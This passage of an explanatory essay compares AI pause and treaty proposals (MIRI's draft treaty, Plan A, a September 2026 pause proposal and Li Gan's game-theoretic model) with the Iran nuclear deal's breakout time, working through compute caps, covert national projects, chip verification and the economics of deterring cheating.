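These are minimum times because they assume that the chips never fail and that the model fits in their memory. A frontier model would not fit in the memory of 16 chips.

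Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall tenfold in a little over two years. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to cut the limit on unregistered clusters from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. In less than six years, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP now, and 16 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the FLOP needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

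Iran's engineers could build better centrifuges, but they could not reduce the separative work that a bomb requires. AI research, however, can reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given capability, so a fixed cap on training allows more capable models every year unless research stops. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and it limits monitored runs to an approved list of techniques. The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large projects with many researchers and chips, but a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

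Some readers thought the caps too low. One commented on MIRI's post that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP, and that California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one above 10²⁶. MIRI's cap would therefore ban models that neither law treats as especially risky. The same reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen those numbers for political feasibility. MIRI agreed and said its own post focused on safety. Another reader argued that clusters of 64 chips would be safe because runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP had caused no catastrophe. The reader estimated that such a cluster would need about 50 years to match one of those runs, even if algorithms became ten times more efficient. MIRI's researchers replied that the estimate should use the chips' FP8 speed, which halves the time to about 25 years, and that most of the disagreement came from their much lower cap on training.

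MIRI's general defence is that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead should brake. That supports a cap below the frontier, but not 10²⁴ FLOP in particular. At the historical rate of progress, raising the cap to 10²⁵ FLOP would use up about two years of safety margin. Negotiators could weigh that loss against the value of the models the higher cap would allow. No cap would help if dangerous AI needs very little training compute. As another commenter noted, one H100 can complete a run of 10²⁰ FLOP in little more than a day, and nobody could police runs that small.

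### Plan A and the compute left to a covert project

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments take joint control of chip production, locate existing chips and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Together they raise a shared limit on AI capability, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Meanwhile, the number of chips keeps growing. The equivalent in the Iran deal would have been to cap the enrichment level but let Iran keep adding centrifuges under inspection.

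The plan depends on how few chips go uncounted. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put the share of AI compute in large data centres that governments could declare at about 99%. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that a well-run Chinese effort could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

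The group's median estimate is that China could hold back 1.5 million H100-equivalents for such a project, before allowing for the chance that the United States detects the effort. In the branch of the scenario where China attempts a covert project, the group assumes it has about 500,000. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so these are about 0.75% and 0.25% of the total.

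Either would be a large project by recent standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google has about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the scenario assumes about tenfold growth by 2029. At 50% utilisation, 500,000 chips could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days.

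Even so, Astral Codex Ten gives the time a covert project would need for a decisive advantage as "somewhere north of a decade". Repeating an old training run would not be enough. The project would have to do the research that leads from permitted models to superintelligence, and the group believes that the pace of this research depends heavily on compute. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal. The group also estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. On that basis, a thirtieth of the compute would slow the work by a factor of about 11:

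5^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 11

Work that would take a leading lab one year would take the covert project 11 years, which agrees with the estimate of more than a decade. This result depends heavily on the assumption that ten times more compute makes work go five times faster. If it only tripled the pace, the covert project would need about five years.

A covert project could also get help from outside. Plan A requires companies to publish nearly all their AI research, so the project could use most new algorithms as soon as they appeared. According to *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, leaked model weights would greatly accelerate covert projects, much as a hidden stock of enriched uranium would shorten a breakout.

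The scenario gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that China would not find the attempt worthwhile. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might gain from signing the deal and cheating even if the covert project never won, because slowing the United States could be a goal in itself. This objection weakens the claim that cheating would be irrational, though China would still have to weigh what it would lose if caught.

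### The dry tinder objection

A covert project has few chips, but a government that openly broke the deal or fooled the auditors would have many. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan makes this danger worse each year, because the deal holds back software from about 2030 while compute grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the group's own estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. One that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

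Unused algorithms also accumulate. Companies may study new techniques, but a joint body of governments decides which are too dangerous to use, and a defector could adopt all the banned ones at once. More companies and countries would acquire enough chips to try this. Forethought concludes that each side would be tempted to move first, for fear that the other was about to.

If compute speeds up research less than the group's fivefold figure implies, dry tinder is less dangerous but covert projects are more dangerous. With the threefold figure used above, the explosion would take about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040, while the covert project would need five years instead of 11.

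Plan A relies on the United States and China each threatening to destroy the other's data centres. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would stop working without regular messages from the other side. If one government cheated, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres. Forethought doubts that either would detect cheating quickly enough, since a delay of days could be fatal, and doubts even more that they would carry out the threat. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. To prevent rapid rebuilding, both would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by 2040 would make up most of the physical economy. The one-year limit on Iran also relied on a threat of force, but it left months to decide and did not require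 the United States to wreck its own industry.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. Forethought calls dry tinder a minor drawback for someone who thinks an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone. But if someone puts the risk at 10% and expects a compute shortage to prevent any explosion, the plan could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

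The AI Futures Project would let compute grow because algorithms are information and spread easily, while chips do not. If permitted projects advance mainly by adding chips, a covert project cannot keep up by copying their algorithms. Forethought agrees, and adds that developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot follow. It still leans towards freezing the number of chips first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later if that went badly, but would struggle to get rid of data centres and factories that had become very valuable.

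Others in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement also wanted tighter limits. One participant preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of chips, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another wanted governments to restrict publication because he feared that researchers would find and publish an algorithm that could run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centres useless. Kokotajlo was open to stricter measures if the political will existed, but worried that restricting speech would leave the public less able to judge the risks.

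### Permitted and banned work on the same chips

Both proposals leave large data centres running, and these can switch to banned work very quickly. Based on the table above, 100,000 chips switched from serving the public to training could pass MIRI's training limit within hours. Iran would have needed weeks or months to switch its centrifuges to making bomb material, and the inspectors' instruments would have detected the change.

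Scher and colleagues define breakout time for AI as the time between a group starting to try to create a superintelligence and succeeding. If chips remain, a country that defied the agreement might succeed quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, the country might need a decade or more just to rebuild, and others would see it doing so. They considered requiring this but decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing every benefit of AI chips. Their draft agreement instead keeps chips where other governments can watch them and disable them if necessary, and allows limits on yearly chip production. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could act to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

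That choice makes safety depend on telling training apart from inference, the running of a finished model. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could restrict a data centre to inference. Monitoring devices built into the chips might work better, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site continuously, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

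Inference can also be dangerous if a finished model can do AI research. Inspectors could then confirm that a data centre was not training any models and still miss work that led towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues consider such work much harder to police than training, because inspectors would have to know what the models were working on. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this risk to matter. In its later post, MIRI cited anecdotal evidence that AI was beginning to significantly speed up development inside AI companies, and noted that OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

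## Proposals to set an AI pause by breakout time

In MIRI's treaty and Plan A, the limits on chips, training or capability come first, and the breakout time follows from them. Negotiators with Iran instead chose a breakout time of one year and looked for limits that would produce it. Miles Brundage applied that idea to AI in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written in June 2025 during the bombing of Iran. He doubted that AI would allow as much warning.

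Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, supports an international inspectorate for AI. He thinks inspectors could follow computer chips more easily than nuclear material, because one company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips and another, ASML, makes the machines that print them. He worries more about what he calls the "last mile". The United States and Israel broadly agreed about Iran's enrichment but not about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Similarly, inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres but would struggle with the largest thousand. They might also miss a company switching off a safety feature that was slowing its attempt to automate AI research. That change might take hours, minutes or even seconds. Other dangerous work might take months or more, and Brundage says nobody knows yet which kind matters most.

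If the last step takes seconds, no government can respond in time. An agreement would have to measure breakout time from an earlier, slower step, such as developing the model.

### A pause that leaves two to three years

A proposal published online in September 2026 would set the length of an AI pause by breakout time. It was intended to influence talks during a planned visit to the United States by China's president, Xi Jinping, later that month. On 8 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea of a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress (2026).

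The proposal would cap the capability of permitted models low enough that a skilled, well-funded violator would still need at least two to three years to build a dangerous one. It counts a model as dangerous if it can improve itself with no human help or can help someone carry out a biological attack. The cap could also exclude models that are harmless in themselves. For example, if a model 80% of the way to the dangerous level sped up research enough, a violator could use it to cover the remaining 20% before anyone noticed.

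By the author's estimates, full self-improvement was one to two years away at the current pace, already less than that margin. The author would therefore delete at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Deletion could add only about six to eight months, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, were that far behind the best closed ones. Even if companies deleted every closed model, a violator could start from the open ones and need roughly 18 to 32 months at the industry's normal pace. The rest of the margin would have to come from slowing the violator down.

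Limits on chips would lengthen breakout time. The paper suggests that permitting a more capable model while halving the chips any one organisation may hold could leave breakout time about the same. Negotiators of the Iran deal made the same kind of trade between Iran's stockpile and its centrifuges, but they had a formula for it.

The terms would also tighten as circumstances changed. Suppose the best permitted model is 20% more powerful than its predecessor, and someone leaks a method that makes AI 20% more efficient. The body running the pause could then order the newer model deleted and return to the older one. If someone released a powerful model openly, deletion would be useless, so the body would lower the chip limit instead. Iran's progress with centrifuges is a parallel. By 2021 Iran had deployed more than a thousand advanced machines (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). A new deal could remove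 them, but Iran's engineers would still know how to build them.

Deleting weights is much harder to verify than diluting uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium before and after dilution, but a company or government that kept a secret copy of a model would still have it. The rule would then mainly slow those who obeyed it. It would also require a country to give up a valuable model because of a leak elsewhere.

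The author proposes an estimated breakout time of three years to be confident that the actual time is at least one year. One year is meant to give slow institutions time to act, though the author admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. The margin allows for an estimate that is three times too long, in which case an estimate of one year would leave only four months. Published estimates for Iran differed by a factor of less than two, and those analysts knew how much work a bomb required.

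A wide range of error also makes the rule harder to apply. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, asked advocates of a pause what metric a deal between the United States and China would use, who would decide whether the parties had satisfied it, and what would happen if they disagreed (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*, 2026). Breakout time provides a metric but doesn't resolve the other two questions. If American experts estimated it at 18 months and Chinese experts at three years, someone would need the authority to choose between the estimates, and that choice could determine whether a company had to delete its best model.

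### Nonlinear progress in uranium and AI

The author argues that such a wide margin is needed because each advance in AI makes the next one come faster, whereas every pound of enriched uranium takes the same work to produce. This is only partly true of uranium. A second bomb's worth of material does take as much work as the first, but within one batch, progress towards weapons grade speeds up sharply, since reaching 20% enrichment takes about 90% of the work.

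Stockpiling enriched uranium reduces the work left to produce enough material for a bomb, but does not make the centrifuges faster. An analyst who knows the stockpile and the number of centrifuges can therefore estimate breakout time by dividing the remaining work by the enrichment rate. A better AI model may both reduce the remaining work and speed up the researchers doing it, so the analyst has to estimate a rate that changes as the work proceeds.

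AI agents can already do some of this research. In a benchmark called PostTrainBench, they get up to ten hours on a single chip to post-train a small language model, which means turning a raw model into a useful one. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best score was 23.2% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. By August, Locus, a system from the company Intology that runs on Claude Opus 5, had reached 44.7%. With more computing power, Locus also produced models that beat the version of Qwen3-1.7B tuned by Qwen's human developers. These results cover only small models and one stage of development, so they do not show how much agents would speed up a whole research programme.

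Forecasts of that speed change quickly. In 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project shortened their estimates of the doubling time for the length of software tasks AI can complete, one from 5.5 months to 4 and the other from 5.5 to 4.5. If ten doublings separated the permitted models from the dangerous level, the revision to 4 months would cut the estimated breakout time from 55 months to 40.

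*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this speed-up mathematically. Gan's scale of capability starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same computing power, research runs ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. A leading country at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway up the scale and three more to reach the top. These numbers describe a scenario and are not measurements.

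The same equations give a rough estimate of the tradeoff between capability and chips. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a violator with a quarter of the chips does research half as fast. The table shows how long a violator that cannot add chips would take to reach the top of the scale. The columns give its computing power as a share of what the leader has at the bottom of the scale.

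| Most capable permitted AI | All of the leader's compute | A quarter | A sixteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the scale | 32 months | 63 months | 127 months |
| Halfway up | 8 months | 15 months | 30 months |

If an agreement let models rise halfway up the scale, it would have to cut chips to about a sixteenth to keep roughly the same breakout time. The September proposal would allow a better model in exchange for halving the chips. Halving the chips would lengthen the breakout time by only about 40%, so the trade would preserve the breakout time only if the new model were slightly better.

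### The response window

Gan mainly considers a pause between two countries, one ahead of the other. The response window is the time a country has to detect a secret advance and act before the violator gains a decisive position. For a leader that has paused, Gan measures this window as the time the follower would need to catch up, minus the time the leader would need to restart its own programme.

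A follower advances in two ways: through its own research, and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up methods the leader has already found. If both work at steady rates, the catch-up time is:

T* = (1/d) · ln(1 + d·G/a)

T* is the number of months the follower needs to catch up, and G is the capability gap between leader and follower when the leader stops. The follower's own research adds a units of capability a month, while diffusion closes a share d of the remaining gap each month. The formula includes a natural logarithm, ln, because diffusion slows as the follower has less left to copy.

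Take a follower six months behind, and call the gap 100 points. While both countries are advancing and the follower keeps pace, it gains 100 points every six months, or 16.7 a month. Suppose 3.4 of those come from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion, so that d is 0.133. If the leader now stops:

T* = (1/0.133) · ln(1 + 13.3/3.4) ≈ 12 months

The follower closes 69 points in the first six months and takes another six months to close the last 31. A follower that gained all 16.7 points a month from its own research would catch up in six months, without slowing down near the end.

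Gan took the six-month and twelve-month figures from the Plan A group and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent, so the doubling is an input to the model rather than a finding. In the full model, where the follower's research accelerates, diffusion has to account for 81% of the follower's initial progress. If followers depend less on copying, a paused leader has less than twelve months.

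### Why the window shrinks

A pause keeps the gap between the two countries fixed, but in Gan's model their computing power still doubles every six months. A follower that waits before cheating is therefore just as far behind when it starts, but has more computing power. The table shows how fast it could catch up and what enough monitoring to deter it would cost each country. Gan measures costs and benefits in arbitrary units, in which each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing.

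| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Cost of monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

Monitoring costs more as the window shrinks because inspectors have less time to detect violations. Once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause in the main example, deterrence costs more than cooperation is worth. Plan A's pause would last five years.

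An inspection standard that is adequate at the start of a pause can also become inadequate later. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, a system that takes ten months to detect it leaves two months before the follower overtakes the leader. After a year of pause, a follower that started cheating would overtake the leader before the same system detected it.

Growing computing power causes this decline, so a freeze on chips would stop it. Gan assumes this growth will continue and looks for other remedies, but the model supports pairing a pause with chip limits.

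### Deterrence with a 32% chance of detection

The monitoring in these examples is surprisingly light. It is meant to make cheating not worth the risk, and Gan calculates the probability of detection this requires from how much a country values each outcome.

| Outcome | Assumed risk of catastrophe | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the other never responds | 20% | 3.2 |
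| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 20% | 0.6 |

A cheat that escapes detection gets 3.2 instead of the 2.5 it would get by complying. If the other country detects the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and both get 1.0. With q as the chance of detection, cheating and complying are equally attractive when:

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q = 2.5

This gives q = 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. The cheat would lose about twice as much if caught as it would gain if not, so a one-in-three chance of being caught is enough to deter it.

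This level of monitoring would miss the other 68% of attempts. It would deter a government with exactly these values, but a government that cheated anyway, because it valued control more highly or thought it could hide better, would probably succeed. Catching 90% of attempts would take six times as much monitoring. In the main example, the two countries would pay for at most 1.7 times as much, which would catch about half of attempts made at the start of the pause. The Iran deal set a higher standard at declared plants, where inspectors expected to notice an open breakout within weeks.

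Deterrence also requires that the threat to restart be believable, which it is in this model because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Even so, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because two countries that each expect the other to race will both race.

### What would move the date

Gan states that the 18.9-month figure follows from chosen inputs and is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and the cost of monitoring is also assumed. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

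| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, under inspection | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
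| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |
| The two are equal in computing power and capability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The first result after the baseline reflects a limit of Gan's example, in which the pause lasts 36 months. If a country started cheating after month 31.8, the pause would end before it could catch up. Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer, which gives both countries more to lose by cheating, but it does not slow the follower down.

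A follower with as much computing power as the leader is the hardest case. Even if it were six months behind and had nothing to copy, it would catch up in 4.4 months, because it would have more chips than the leader had when making the same progress. Halving the cost of monitoring would let an agreement start, but by Gan's formula the agreement would hold for only about five months.

Slowing the spread of methods to the follower would delay its catch-up more than slowing its hardware growth. Halving the rate at which methods spread lengthens catch-up from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Plan A's publication requirement would instead make methods spread faster.

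The model also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. In the main scenario, the follower's lead would be brief. Even if it cheated from the first day and the leader stayed paused for all 36 months, the leader would still reach the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. The breakout matters only if the follower can use a temporary lead, for example to attack or coerce its rival. Gan also fixes the leader's own window for cheating at 12 months. If that window shrank too, and a year of full-speed progress were decisive, cooperation would end at month 12.4.

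Gan leaves out several factors that could help or hurt an agreement. Countries that expected to renew it repeatedly would have more reason to comply, but false alarms, findings that only one side can see, and investment in chips during the pause could all make cooperation harder.

The dates are most sensitive to the assumed risk of catastrophe. If both countries race, that risk is 40% in the game but 80% in Gan's own simulation. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause would gradually make racing less deadly and the threat more believable, but cooperation would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario with a 28% risk, the threat works from the first day, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts about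 three days.
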